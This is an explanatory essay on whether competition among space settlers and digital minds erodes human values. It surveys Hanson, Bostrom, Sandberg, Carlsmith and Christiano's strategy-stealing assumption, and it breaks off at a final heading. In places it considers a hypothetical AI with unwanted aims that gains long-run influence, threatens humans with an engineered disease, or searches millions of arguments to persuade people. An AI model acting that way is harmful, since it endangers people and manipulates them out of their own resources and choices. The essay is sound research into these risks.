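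The only disadvantage of doing so is that the probes must carry extra instructions. A probe that can cross space, build a factory and launch copies of itself already needs a capable AI system, star charts and an enormous technical library. An order to create good lives at the end might add a billionth to this data, and the data are a small part of a probe that also carries engines, fuel and shielding. Shulman therefore supposed a loss of speed of perhaps one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts, far less than the random variation from uneven gaps between stars or collisions with debris.

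Even a trillionth would be fatal in an endless race. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so settlers from any one place can reach only those within some billions of light years. This limits the distance over which selection at the frontier can act. Shulman added that selection would have little new variation to act on. Computers can compare several copies of a program and correct errors, so the instruction to create good lives need not decay from one generation to the next as a gene might.

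Early in the race, the Eudaimonians would use large amounts of resources for speed whenever this brought more resources under their control than it used up. As the last free oases disappear, extra speed brings in less, and they stop. Locusts that care only about the frontier would go on dismantling whole star systems for a minute chance of one more colony.

The first reader to respond accepted the main point on two conditions: the patient group must control a large fraction of the frontier at the start, and it must compete as aggressively as everyone else until its oases are too far back to affect the race. That would take a great deal of foresight and self-control, though engineers could presumably build patience into a probe more easily than they could find it in a person. Hanson also replied, directing Shulman to the chapter's passage on settlers who stay behind. The two positions are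 close, except that in the chapter good lives behind the frontier are an accident that selection fails to prevent, while Shulman's Eudaimonians plan them.

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay that generalises the 1998 argument, accepts that Shulman's reply narrows the gap between some values but not all of them. Settlers who object to causing pollution in space, for example, would still be at a disadvantage to settlers who want to expand. They can't pollute now and refrain later, because refraining now is all they want. The same would be true of anyone who refuses to build probes that suffer, if the fastest design required suffering. Shulman's argument protects goods that can wait, but not limits on how people may behave in the meantime or the welfare of whoever makes the journey.

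It also assumes that somebody builds the probes with the right instructions, which raises the wider question of when agents with good values can copy a winning strategy. Error correction preserves everything the first builders wrote, including their mistakes.

### How much a race would burn

Hanson's selection effect depends on many short hops, with a new round of competition after each. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) starts from the possibility that hops could be very long. Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong had argued earlier that a small part of one solar system would be enough to send a self-copying probe to every reachable galaxy, and that each probe could then settle the stars around it. Settlement would then take about two generations. In the illustration above, colonies that spend a tenth of their resources on music almost vanish from the edge after 50 generations, but after two they still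 have 81 per cent of the successors they would otherwise have had.

The physics of speed also limits the waste. If a group turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, the probes travel at

$$v = c\sqrt{1 - f^2}$$

where c is the speed of light. With half the resources in the probes, they reach 87 per cent of light speed. With a tenth they reach 99.5 per cent, and with a hundredth 99.995. For a given set of probes, the last step takes ten times the resources and adds half of 1 per cent to the speed.

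That isn't quite decisive against Hanson, because a small gain in speed can decide who arrives first. Over a billion light years, a probe that is half of 1 per cent faster arrives about five million years earlier. The better reason to expect limited waste is that probes can't go arbitrarily fast. Dust and gas strike harder as speed rises, and Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at roughly 99.7 per cent of light speed, although a long thin probe could go faster. Reaching such speeds takes a tiny part of the resources within reach. Sandberg therefore does not support the view that large-scale settlement must waste a significant share of them.

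Starting wealth matters more than values in this version of the race. If two groups have the same technology and each can see what the other is doing, the richer one can send equally heavy probes to the same destinations faster and win everywhere. If the poorer group concentrates on a few targets, the richer can do the same. The poorer group can still win by doing things in a better order. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away and takes 240 years. Its rival would need 361 years by the direct route, but gets there in 214 if it first gathers resources nearby, provided that it does so for more than 7 years and less than about 40. A group that wants good lives in the end would do well to accumulate resources first, as Shulman advises.

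Sandberg allows one important exception. When both sides have reached the speed limit, extra resources can still buy extra probes, which then work like lottery tickets. A standard model of contests shows how costly this could become. Let n equal groups compete for a prize worth V, and let each group's chance of winning be its share of total spending. Each group then does best to spend V(n − 1)/n², so that together they spend

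$$V\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Two groups waste half the value of the prize between them, and ten groups waste 90 per cent, so the number of independent competitors may matter more than how greedy any of them is. These figures assume that additional probes keep improving the odds and that the groups have the resources to build them. If a few probes per target make arrival nearly certain, and the faster side is known in advance, most of the waste disappears.

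*Relativistic Colonization* is more pessimistic. Its probes collect matter during the flight, copy themselves and improve their own design, which brings back the many rounds of competition that Sandberg's long hops avoid. To use matter that is at rest, a fast probe must speed some of it up and throw the rest backwards, where it is harder for later arrivals to use. The essay concludes that a large proportion of all reachable resources could be used as rocket fuel. One reader objected that picking up matter would slow a probe down, and that detours to find it would take more time than a rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed would save. The reply was that stops could be rare. The exchange provides a possible mechanism for great waste, but nobody in it calculated how much fuel such a race would use.

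The competition might also end before anyone leaves the Solar System. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the governance of space, argues that control may be settled first on Earth, through AI or self-copying machines, or in the Solar System, by whoever first surrounds the Sun with enough solar collectors. Collectors would power the mining of material for more collectors, so a short lead could become overwhelming. A single winner could then send out settlers with one set of aims. Competition at the frontier would have little variety to select from, but the winner's aims would already have prevailed through competition nearer home.

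### Rules for what nobody owns

The race in Hanson's model depends on the ground rule that whoever reaches an oasis first owns it, which makes speed worth more than anything else a settler might want. If settlers instead divided the unclaimed oases before departure, and could rely on one another to respect the division, they would gain nothing by arriving early. A lineage would still need surviving seeds to spread, but nothing would push it to launch so early that only one survived. The enormous value of armour would shrink, as would the pressure to strip an oasis and move on. Colonists could delay a launch to hold a concert without losing their next oasis.

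The slower drift described by the replicator equation does not depend on which rule applies, and thrifty owners might even buy oases from those who prefer to spend. Hanson's stay-put settlers would also survive a change of rule, since they rely on the strength of defence rather than the law. Shulman's point about postponement holds under either rule, but it matters most when latecomers are shut out.

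Hanson suggests that the analysis could extend to companies that colonise spaces of possible concepts and designs. A firm that enters an empty market resembles a seed at a virgin oasis if its early arrival keeps others out for good, but often it doesn't. Hanson notes that people well behind a frontier have recently competed very effectively with those on it, thanks to economies of scale that the model rules out for distant stars. The model is therefore a poor guide to any economy in which latecomers can catch up.

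Hanson left property rights out because they would be hard to enforce, and that difficulty remains. Sandberg treats claimed resources as safe because a defender can destroy them before an invader profits, but this protects only oases where someone already lives. He therefore warns that bad ground rules, or none, could still lead to major waste if settlers lose contact before they agree on better ones. Settlers would have to take any agreement made on Earth with them, perhaps as instructions that their probes cannot alter. Shulman's Eudaimonians use such instructions to carry their values, but the agreement would work only if every group that launched probes had installed them.

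## Bostrom's argument that digital minds could lose what people value

The colonists in Hanson's model are little more than rules for when to leave a star and how far to fly, so the model can't show whether they would still sing or enjoy one another's company. Bostrom asked what competition would do to the minds themselves, mainly digital minds, which run on computers. These could include AI systems designed from scratch and emulations, or "ems", computer models of particular human brains that are detailed enough to think and behave as the original person would.

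Chapter 11 of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* places these minds in something close to a permissive rule framework, in which cheap digital minds arrive fairly quickly and no single power controls the world. Together with an earlier essay, the chapter supports the following argument:

1. People's present preferences do not maximise the number of their descendants.
2. If some people or minds want more descendants, and their descendants inherit this wish, they will become a larger part of the population.
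3. Digital minds can multiply as fast as anyone can supply them with computers, so a change that would take humans many generations could happen very quickly.
4. Copying continues until an extra copy earns no more than it costs to run.
5. Minds that drop traits which cost more than they earn can then undercut the others and replace them.
6. The traits that pay for themselves may not be the ones people value, so competition could remove much of what makes life good.

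Bostrom's evidence about reproduction comes from *The Future of Humanity* (2009). People use contraception and spend years in education, although both reduce the number of children they have. If present conditions lasted for many generations, Bostrom would expect people to evolve an aversion to contraceptives and a strong desire for big families. Culture could produce the same result sooner. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, averaged nine children per woman according to the 1985 research he cites, and the sect grew even though many members left. If half of the children left and the rest all married within the community, each couple would still have 4.5 successors there, and the community would more than double every generation. It would shrink only if more than seven children in nine left.

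Incomes have risen despite such groups because the economy has grown faster than the population. In the decades before Bostrom wrote, the world economy grew by about 3 per cent a year, while the population grew by just over 1 per cent. That gap depends on how slowly humans reproduce, and digital minds would not be limited to that pace.

### Copying until wages reach the cost of a computer

Raising and training a human worker takes 15 to 30 years, but copying a trained digital worker takes about as long as loading a program. Suppose that N copies of a digital bookkeeper can each earn 100/√N dollars an hour, and that each copy costs a dollar an hour to run. A single bookkeeper earns 100 dollars an hour. People can profit by adding copies until there are 10,000, when each copy earns only what it costs to run. If computers then become ten times cheaper, the number rises to a million and the wage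 falls to ten cents, which again only covers the running cost, so none of the bookkeepers is better off.

Hanson reaches the same conclusion about ems. In a passage from his 2016 book on ems, quoted by the economics site Econlib, he says wages fall to nearly the full cost of the hardware that an em's brain needs. He states two assumptions: enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and ems have not organised to avoid competing with one another. The first is fairly easy to satisfy, because a few willing ems can supply any number of workers. The second is much harder to satisfy. An effective union of ems, or a legal limit on copying, would keep wages up.

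Secure property also protects some minds from poverty. Bostrom imagines clans that each begin with some capital and choose their own policies. Some spend everything and become poor. Others reproduce without limit until their members can barely afford to exist. More careful clans grow more slowly than their capital, so their members get richer. These clans can stay rich unless a government taxes them to support the children of the others, which would move everyone closer to subsistence.

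But most minds could still be poor, as a reader argued in the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter. Suppose two clans each have an income of a million dollars a day, and a mind needs one dollar a day to survive. The first clan has 1,000 members living on 1,000 dollars each, and the second has a million members living on one dollar each. The first clan then receives half of all income, but 99.9 per cent of minds live at subsistence. Another reader had proposed treating a person and all their copies as one "citizen unit", with a fixed number of votes and responsibility for its own members. That would stop a clan from winning elections by making copies, or from living at others' expense, but most of the population could still belong to crowded clans.

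### Minds that only work

The first outcome that worries Bostrom is a population of minds that do little besides work. If an em tires as a human does, its employer could erase it at the end of the day and load a saved copy made just after a holiday and a good night's sleep. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, a 2010 paper by Shulman, describes a more extreme version, in which an employer could save an em at its most productive moment, copy it for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. Human productivity varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom, so the gain could be large. Jobs that require long memory, such as writing a book, would need longer-lived workers, but many ems might experience only a single day.

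These workers might not object. Employers would choose to copy people who work well under such conditions, and someone terrified of being deleted that evening probably wouldn't work well. Bostrom adds that investors could select workers who hand back any wages above what they need, so it would matter little whether they were legally employees or slaves. A commenter in the reading group, apparently Hanson, called this fanciful, arguing that workers near subsistence have almost nothing to hand back and that employers only need people willing to have copies of themselves work for low wages. The commenter also argued that a low wage is not like slavery, since most people in history were poor but not slaves.

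Over longer periods, competition could change digital minds as well as select among them. They might gain concentration and commitment to their work and lose whatever no longer helps them compete, a process Assadi compares to whales losing their feet. Bostrom sees no guarantee that humour, romance, sport, parenting or much else that people value would remain useful. The fittest minds might spend their lives doing repetitive work at full effort, solely to improve some measure of output by a tiny amount.

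### Systems with no one inside

In Bostrom's other outcome, individual minds split into specialized modules. Researchers learn to isolate the parts of an em that do particular jobs and connect them to parts of other ems. An em first stops doing its own arithmetic because a specialist module does it better. It then outsources its conversation, and eventually the decisions about its own life. Modules that conform to common standards are easier to combine, so more and more modules conform. An em that still does everything itself makes a living less efficiently than its rivals.

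Competition could eventually produce a technologically advanced society in which no one is conscious. Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) discusses a passage in which Bostrom compares such a society to a Disneyland without children. It might contain structures more intelligent than anything alive today, but if none of them could experience anything, its wealth would benefit nobody.

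Bostrom offers this as a possibility and does not estimate how likely it is. He also considers why it might not happen. A mathematics module may work well only with a language module that fits it, and both may need to fit the part of the mind that makes decisions. The most efficient system would then resemble a whole mind, and outsourcing would hardly work. He sees no compelling reason to be confident of this, since the human arrangement may be best only for brains made of neurons, but he also gives no evidence that loose collections of modules would do better.

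In Bostrom's argument, the old-fashioned ems lose out if resources flow from less efficient minds to more efficient ones. That condition matters a great deal when property is secure. An em that lives on wages depends entirely on its efficiency, but one that owns enough capital can go on doing its own arithmetic, even if that is less efficient.

### Hanson's more favourable view of the same world

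Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of emulated minds, or "ems". He expects ems to take over most jobs and the world economy to double every few weeks. According to the summary on the book's website, ems live in a few hot, dense cities, spend most of their time in virtual reality, and work most of the time because their wages are near subsistence. Humans live comfortably at the margins. Even so, the publisher's description says that to most ems "it seems good to be an em".

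Hanson describes much the same mechanism as Bostrom, but with a far less bleak result. One reason is that Hanson's ems are materially comfortable. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes his expectation that in virtual reality they will never experience hunger, disease or intense pain. A retired em can run very slowly, which is cheap, and live on its savings. Whether such minds are poor is partly a matter of definition. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of the book, suggests that one could equally well call them rich people with high living expenses. Bostrom accepts much of this, and grants that ems might work in mountain palaces or beside a blue lagoon, because virtual scenery costs little.

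Hanson and Bostrom disagree more about how far minds would change. Hanson's ems remain recognisably human, so he predicts their behaviour from what economists and psychologists know about people. Bostrom expects the era of human-like ems to be very brief, because millions of copied researchers would be working on something better. Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, goes further than either. He thinks extreme competition, combined with an ability to edit minds, must eventually remove everything that isn't as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies.

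The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that Hanson's own assumptions undermine his picture even if nobody edits the ems. Caplan wrote that Hanson often infers what ems will do from what humans do in the same situation. But Hanson also says that employers will copy only a tiny, carefully chosen sample of humans. Caplan asked why they wouldn't choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. This is a strong objection to treating the typical person as a guide to the typical em, though it doesn't support Bostrom's larger fears. Choosing among existing people can produce a world of workaholics, but it can't remove anything that every human has. If all humans are conscious and need some company, their copies will be conscious and need company too, until someone learns to edit them.

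The rest of the disagreement is about values. In the book's chapter *Choices*, Hanson says that whether the age of ems would be good or bad depends on the criteria. He gives a lot of weight to how ems would see their own lives and to how many ems there would be. In a passage that the reading group reproduced, he compares people who recoil from this future to parents who disown a child. He says that foragers despised the ways of farmers, and farmers those of industrial workers, yet most of us would have advised them to get to know their descendants before rejecting them. He accepts that anyone who has studied the ems' lives closely and still wants to disown them may be right.

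Caplan asked Hanson to rate possible futures numerically and published the answers on Econlib (2016). Hanson gave extinction a 2 and reaching the stage of ems, or brain emulations, a 5. If biological humans died out a year after that stage began, he would lower the 5 only to 4.9. Caplan replied that human extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened. Forecasts about wages or technology could not settle their disagreement, because Hanson counts ems as successors whose lives continue the human story, while Caplan does not think they could make up for the loss of humanity.

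Hanson's appeal to the ems' own opinion also has a weakness. If employers copy only minds that like this kind of life, nearly all ems will like it, whatever it contains. Their approval would be good evidence that they aren't miserable, but poor evidence that nothing of value had been lost, because minds that missed what was lost would have been copied less.

### From costly to lost

Suppose one of the digital bookkeepers likes to hum, and humming takes 1 per cent of its computing. It now costs $1.01 an hour to run, but competition from silent copies holds its wage at a dollar. In a richer economy, the humming bookkeeper would save a little less. At subsistence, it runs at a loss and will have to stop unless somebody pays the difference. Falling incomes are so important to Bostrom's argument because they make even a slight disadvantage a reason not to run a mind at all.

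But the humming would disappear only if it cost more than it brought in, someone could remove it without damaging the skills that employers want, and nobody with money was willing to pay for it. A trait that people value could survive if any one of these conditions failed, so the outcome may differ from one trait to another.

### Consciousness

In *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview on the ForeCast podcast, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the danger to an employer who cancels all holidays except those that make staff more productive, and then replaces the staff with minds that never needed a holiday. Consciousness might be lost in the same way. Carlsmith has also argued that it might not be. If any intelligent agent that models itself and can introspect is conscious, then the winners of a hard competition would have to be conscious, because they would need to be extremely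 intelligent.

Whether machines can be conscious is a separate question. Carlsmith imagines that your brain turns out to be a computer made of gold, and he thinks a silver computer running the same program would also be conscious. If a surgeon replaced the gold parts with silver ones a few at a time, he argues, you would notice no difference. When you look inward and conclude that you are conscious, nothing in that process depends on whether your brain is gold. And if your makers had chosen the metal by tossing a coin, it would be strange to say you were lucky to get the metal that made you conscious.

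Real brains are harder cases because they may not be computers in this sense. They also rely on particular molecules, such as ATP, which carries energy in cells, and it may be impossible to replace these without redesigning everything else. Critics add that simulating a brain might not produce consciousness, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Carlsmith takes these difficulties seriously but still thinks it very plausible that digital systems could be conscious.

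Even if he is right, consciousness might not survive competition. The gold and silver brains run the same program on different materials, whereas competition would change the program. Bostrom's outsourcing em gradually changes its organisation, and at some point the arguments about gold and silver brains no longer apply to it.

Whether such systems would be conscious depends on which theory of consciousness is true. According to global workspace theory, people are conscious of information when their brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. A set of modules that all share information might meet this condition, while a chain in which each module passes a result to the next probably would not. If self-modelling is enough, as in Carlsmith's hopeful case, a competitive system would be likely to qualify, although it might be one vast mind that had replaced millions. Integrated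 information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure, regardless of what the system computes. If that theory is correct, ordinary computers could imitate a person perfectly and feel nothing, and consciousness could vanish with the first ems, long before minds were split into modules.

Whichever theory of consciousness is true, an unconscious design has no advantage over a conscious one that does the same work at the same price. Consciousness disappears only if the cheapest good design happens to lack it, and no one yet knows whether it would.

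Customers might pay for some work to be done by conscious minds. Bostrom suggests that a concert audience may want the pianist to experience the music, and might think of an unconscious performer as an elaborate jukebox. That demand would protect some conscious pianists for as long as people with such tastes had money, but it probably wouldn't protect many conscious workers in jobs like bookkeeping. Buyers would also need a way to tell whether a worker was conscious. Carlsmith hopes that researchers could inspect an AI system's internal workings to learn whether it believes what it reports about itself, but he adds that a perfectly honest system might be confused about whether it is conscious.

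Of all these traits, consciousness probably matters most, partly because so much computing may eventually happen outside biological brains. Carlsmith estimates very roughly that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as one H100, a chip companies use to run AI. He expects that biological brains will eventually do only a tiny fraction of an advanced civilisation's computing. If the rest is unconscious, nearly all thinking will happen without anyone experiencing it.

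### Pleasure and play

Most people say they are fairly happy. In the surveys cited in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom 2014), the average answer was 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Bostrom thinks this is weak evidence about ems, because their owners could adjust their moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. How happy ems were would depend on which mood was most productive.

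Bostrom says we don't know which emotions would make digital minds most productive. If people work best in a state of joyful eagerness, owners who care only about profit would fill the world with joyful workers. But cheerful people may also be more prone to flights of fancy, and most jobs may be better suited to anxious concentration on avoiding mistakes. Cheerfulness might have evolved mainly to impress other people by showing that one was healthy and well liked. Assadi likewise lists both more joy in work and more fear of underperforming as changes that might make digital minds better at their jobs.

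Pleasure is not obviously a disadvantage in competition, so it is hard to say in advance that the outcome would be a loss. But the worst case is worse than an empty world, because if fear is productive, competition would create suffering on an enormous scale as well as remove something good. Advanced AI systems might also feel neither pleasure nor pain, because an explicit representation of their goals might guide them better. Carlsmith considers whether getting what one wants automatically brings pleasure, in which case any successful agent would feel some, but he finds this harder to believe than the similar claim about consciousness.

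Play is more clearly at risk. In animals it occurs mostly among the young, who use it to learn skills they will need later. If an employer can copy a skilled adult, or move a skill directly from one AI system to another, new workers don't need a childhood to learn in. This argument is better than most in the chapter, because copying replaces the function that made play worth the time and energy. Still, someone has to learn each skill first. AlphaZero, an AI system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, mastered chess by playing millions of games against itself. Practice through games may therefore survive wherever there is something new to learn, though unless the player enjoyed it, it would not be play in the sense that people value.

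### Beauty, friendship and care for the weak

Art, music and humour seem wasteful, yet evolution produced the people who enjoy them. Bostrom suggests that many such behaviours may be hard-to-fake signals of qualities that others can't easily observe. Only a healthy peacock can maintain an extravagant tail, and only a clever or confident person can make a whole room laugh. If digital minds also had hidden qualities, they might keep making art, music and jokes to demonstrate them.

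Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that worthwhile forms of extravagant display would survive among digital minds. First, many such displays in nature serve to attract mates, and digital minds would probably reproduce by copying. Second, they could prove their qualities with fewer resources. Banks already judge borrowers by their accounts rather than by expensive watches, and an auditor might inspect a digital mind's code or test it in a simulation. Third, even if display survived, it might not be worth having. For example, rival chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, competed for status by publicly destroying their own wealth.

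Some people hope that good design produces beauty automatically, as it seems to in a running gazelle. Carlsmith is not convinced, noting that missiles are not especially beautiful. But beautiful surroundings have a better chance of surviving than the making of art, because they may take almost no resources to provide in a virtual world. The commenter who defended ems' low wages accepted that luxurious scenery must not distract them too much from work, but thought this would be easy to achieve. A worker might therefore spend the day on a beautiful virtual mountain terrace and have no time to make art.

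Friendship's role in cooperation is a stronger reason to expect it to survive. Minds that trust one another need fewer guards and contracts and less supervision. But Bostrom reports Shulman's argument that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of ems so devoted to a common goal that members would delete themselves for it. Copies of one person might find such loyalty natural. This extreme cooperation need not involve much friendship, because friends usually like each other as particular people, while a member of a superorganism may regard itself and its fellows as replaceable. Audits could also replace friendship as a basis for trust, as they could replace display, by letting strangers cooperate safely without affection.

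Carlsmith notes that cooperation gives the least support to care for the weak, because the weak have little to offer in return. Biological humans would be among the weak in this world. They might not need anyone's care if they own property, and according to the reading group's notes, people with some capital would probably do quite well. Those who own nothing would depend on the generosity of others. Bostrom points out that fortunes could become so large that giving away a very small fraction would make everyone rich. A generous lineage could therefore help a great many people without slowing its own growth much, provided that the number of people in need grew more slowly than its wealth. That number could easily grow as fast or faster if the needy can copy themselves.

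### Whether the loss would be bad

Bostrom argues that evolution's progress from simple molecules to creatures who write music does not show that the process can be trusted. That progress may have been luck. If life on almost every planet died out before observers evolved, the few observers who exist would still look back on a history of apparent progress. Even if past progress was inevitable, it might not continue.

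In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith uses an analogy of three fish to make a related point. A small fish gives rise to a middle-sized fish, which will give rise to a big fish that eats the middle-sized one. The middle-sized fish can be glad the process got this far and still have every reason to stop it. Similarly, people can be grateful for the competition that created them without wanting it to replace them.

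Another reason for optimism is that superintelligent winners might discover objective truths about what is good, if there are any, and act on them. Carlsmith thinks they might well discover such truths but might not act on them. Getting mathematics right usually makes an agent more powerful, so competition favours it. But if caring about goodness made an agent even slightly less powerful, enough competition would favour minds that knew what was good but cared less about it.

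None of this shows that the resulting world would be worthless. Carlsmith calls the winners "locusts" but is uneasy about the word because it makes them sound like mindless pests. To win, they would have to build excellent spaceships and understand the universe deeply. If they were also conscious, their lives might matter, and their world might be about as good or bad as wild nature is now. People already disagree about how good or bad wild nature is.

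Bostrom also allows that his world of constant work could seem abhorrent, worthless or merely impoverished, depending on what one values. Someone who cares only about pleasure would have no complaint about joyful workers who never hear music, but someone who thinks a good life needs friendship, art and discovery would find that world much poorer, however happy its inhabitants were. Assadi adds that a good future can still be a disaster compared with what was possible, because the best future might be many times better than a merely good one. It would be strange if the traits that help minds spread were exactly those that make a future best.

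## Whether agents with good values can copy the winning strategies

Value erosion need not occur even if the traits that spread aren't the ones that make a future good. Agents who want a good future could notice which behaviour wins, adopt it while the competition lasts, and then spend what they gained on the things they care about. Shulman's Eudaimonians do this in their race against the Locusts.

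The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) put the idea in a general form in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with unwanted aims could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would give them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later how to use it, which matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

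The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then "steal", or copy, that strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

Suppose an AI system that wants to fill the universe with paperclips controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, and humans control the rest. Following an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor, Christiano divides the humans into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI system. If every group gathers resources as effectively as the AI system does, by symmetry each should end up with as much as the AI system, and humans should keep 99 per cent. A minority can't always copy a majority in the same way. For example, if the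 majority does business mainly with people who share its values, a minority that does the same has fewer partners.

Keeping 99 per cent is reassuring only if the competition doesn't shrink the total. Christiano thinks the total is roughly fixed, because it depends mostly on facts about distant stars. Human decisions might bring space settlement forward by decades, but astronomical changes take billions of years.

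If the assumption holds, the argument for drift fails. The choir's trustees can stop paying for concerts and reinvest everything, as their thriftier rival does. The two funds then no longer differ in spending, so neither gains on the other. The trustees lose only the concerts they would have funded in the meantime, and they can eventually devote half of a vast fortune to music.

Most people won't postpone everything they enjoy, though. Christiano considers humans who put only a tenth of their resources into influencing the future, while the AI system puts in everything. The AI system's 1 per cent share could then become about 10 per cent of the eventual influence. He calls this a one-time advantage, since whatever people set aside for the future can still grow as fast as the AI system's wealth. That is right if they never touch their savings, but if they draw on them every year, their share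 shrinks every year. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, replied that even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the universe's potential value.

Christiano did not think the assumption was strictly true. He listed eleven ways it could fail, but recommended it as a useful approximation for finding problems. He worried most that people might not learn to give AI systems the aims they want. Then only someone who shared the AI systems' aims could benefit from their abilities. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith set that problem aside and asked whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if people could give AI systems any aims they liked.

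### Why agreement doesn't work with locusts

Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two problems. One is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than they would be under an agreement they could have made. In an arms race, for example, both countries would prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things. The other is that good values can be a handicap in themselves, so their holders lose ground even when no agreement would benefit everyone.

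A small model that Dai proposed in the discussion of *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* helps to show the difference. Players A and B each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second by using up part of what they have. Each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total effort. If A uses up a and B uses up b, A ends with

$$U_A = \frac{1}{2} - a + \frac{a}{a+b}$$

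When both players want to keep as much as possible, each does best to use up a quarter of a galaxy in the race. They split the second galaxy evenly and end with 0.75 galaxies each. If they had agreed to split it without racing, each would have had a whole galaxy. Both would gain from the agreement, so they only need a way to trust each other. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this, partly because better technology may make commitments more credible.

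Now suppose that B has locust-like values. B burns its entire half, because it sees no point in saving any. The same formula gives A's options:

| | A uses up | A's share of the second galaxy | A ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a similar rival | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Race against a similar rival | 0.25 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Race against a locust, A's best reply | 0.21 | 29% | 0.59 |
| Race against a locust, A copies it | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |

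A could copy the locust and win half of the second galaxy, but it would have nothing left of the first, so it does better to accept a smaller share. A can't make a deal with B either, because B likes burning resources and A has nothing to offer in return for restraint. Carlsmith compares this to trying to cooperate with a leopard.

A might be able to bargain with a milder rival that cares only about new territory and doesn't enjoy the burning. Such a rival would win 71 per cent of the second galaxy in a race, so it should accept that share without racing. A would then end with 0.79. That is much better than racing, because the agreement prevents the waste, but well short of what A would get from an even split, because the terms still depend on who would have won the race.

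Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed with Dai about how many resources anyone would burn. As he understood it, a very small fraction of resources could launch an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so burning more would hardly help. He also thought strongly locust-like values fairly unlikely, which would make negotiation easier. Dai answered that players who can't go faster can still send more ships. Sandberg allowed this exception. The size of the waste depends on how soon additional ships stop improving the odds, and Dai's model assumes that they never do.

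Carlsmith admits that he makes his case easier by choosing which rival good values face. Some conceivable set of values almost certainly has an advantage over good ones, but competition may never produce it. He still sees some pressure toward such values, because an agent that comes to want power for its own sake may compete slightly better than one that wants it for something else. Full-blown locusts could therefore develop gradually.

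A member of Carlsmith's audience doubted that competition erodes goodness, because firms in a market compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever can pay. A world of unconscious agents that want staples and paperclips could be full of mutually beneficial trades yet contain nothing that humans value.

### How serious the handicaps are

Besides the locust example, Carlsmith and Christiano suggest several reasons why good values might be a disadvantage, and some depend heavily on the ground rules.

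Moral constraints are the most familiar obstacle to copying. An agent that won't lie, cheat or steal has fewer strategies than one that will. A permissive framework narrows this gap by stopping everyone from stealing, but a scrupulous agent may also refuse to do things the framework allows, such as misleading customers in legal ways or building minds that suffer. Honesty attracts trading partners, but an unscrupulous rival can be honest whenever that benefits it. A constraint therefore becomes an advantage only if others can tell who is really bound by it. Digital minds might be able to prove that they are bound by opening their code to inspection. That could help agents with good values, but also any others that keep the same constraints, whatever their goals.

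The winning strategy may also do harm that good agents care about and their rivals don't. Suppose that the most productive factories run on minds that suffer, and that using them would double an agent's final wealth. An agent without strict constraints might decide that the good it could do later outweighs the suffering, and copy the strategy. The suffering would still offset some of its gain, while a rival indifferent to suffering would keep the full benefit. Carlsmith extends the worry to politics. Liberal societies have competed well for about a century, which suggests that decent arrangements can be an advantage, but he considers this weak evidence about all possible political systems. Good values could have the advantage if cruelty turned out to be inefficient, but nobody knows whether it will.

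People who want humans to survive must protect human bodies from plagues and ruined ecosystems. An AI system that cares only about paperclips could threaten humans with an engineered disease, and humans couldn't make the same threat in return. Christiano points out that the asymmetry could also run the other way, because machines depend on complicated infrastructure that may be just as vulnerable. In the peaceful world of the permissive framework, such threats are illegal, so only the cost of looking after people remains. For a fixed number of people, that cost becomes a tiny fraction of a growing fortune, unless land and energy prices rise as fast as the fortune. Human fragility is therefore a handicap mainly where the rules against violence fail.

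Preventing unwanted changes in values also takes resources, which an agent that doesn't care what its successors want can use for other things. Probes with fixed instructions need very few, as Shulman argued. People who want their values to keep developing may need many more, because they must allow changes that come from learning and prevent those that come from competitive pressure. Christiano worries less about ordinary change between generations. A sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the future had little chance of getting what he wanted, but one who trusted later generations to be wiser only had to make sure that nothing rash happened first.

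Careless agents also lose control of their successors, but successors that drift towards growth will gain share from those that drift towards spending more. Selection therefore maintains locust-like values without any effort from the agents. An agent that imitates a locust for long enough might also come to share its values. Of all the handicaps, this one is the least likely to favour good values.

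Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others. Christiano imagines that it is easier to convert people to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtle mixture of concerns. A powerful AI system might search through millions of arguments for one that works. Secure property doesn't prevent this, because people who change their minds give their resources away voluntarily. They could avoid persuasive strangers, but they would lose much of what makes life worthwhile. Good values might still spread more easily, since most people would probably rather hear about music and friendship than about burning galaxies. That advantage would shrink if most of the minds worth persuading were not human.

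### When caution loses

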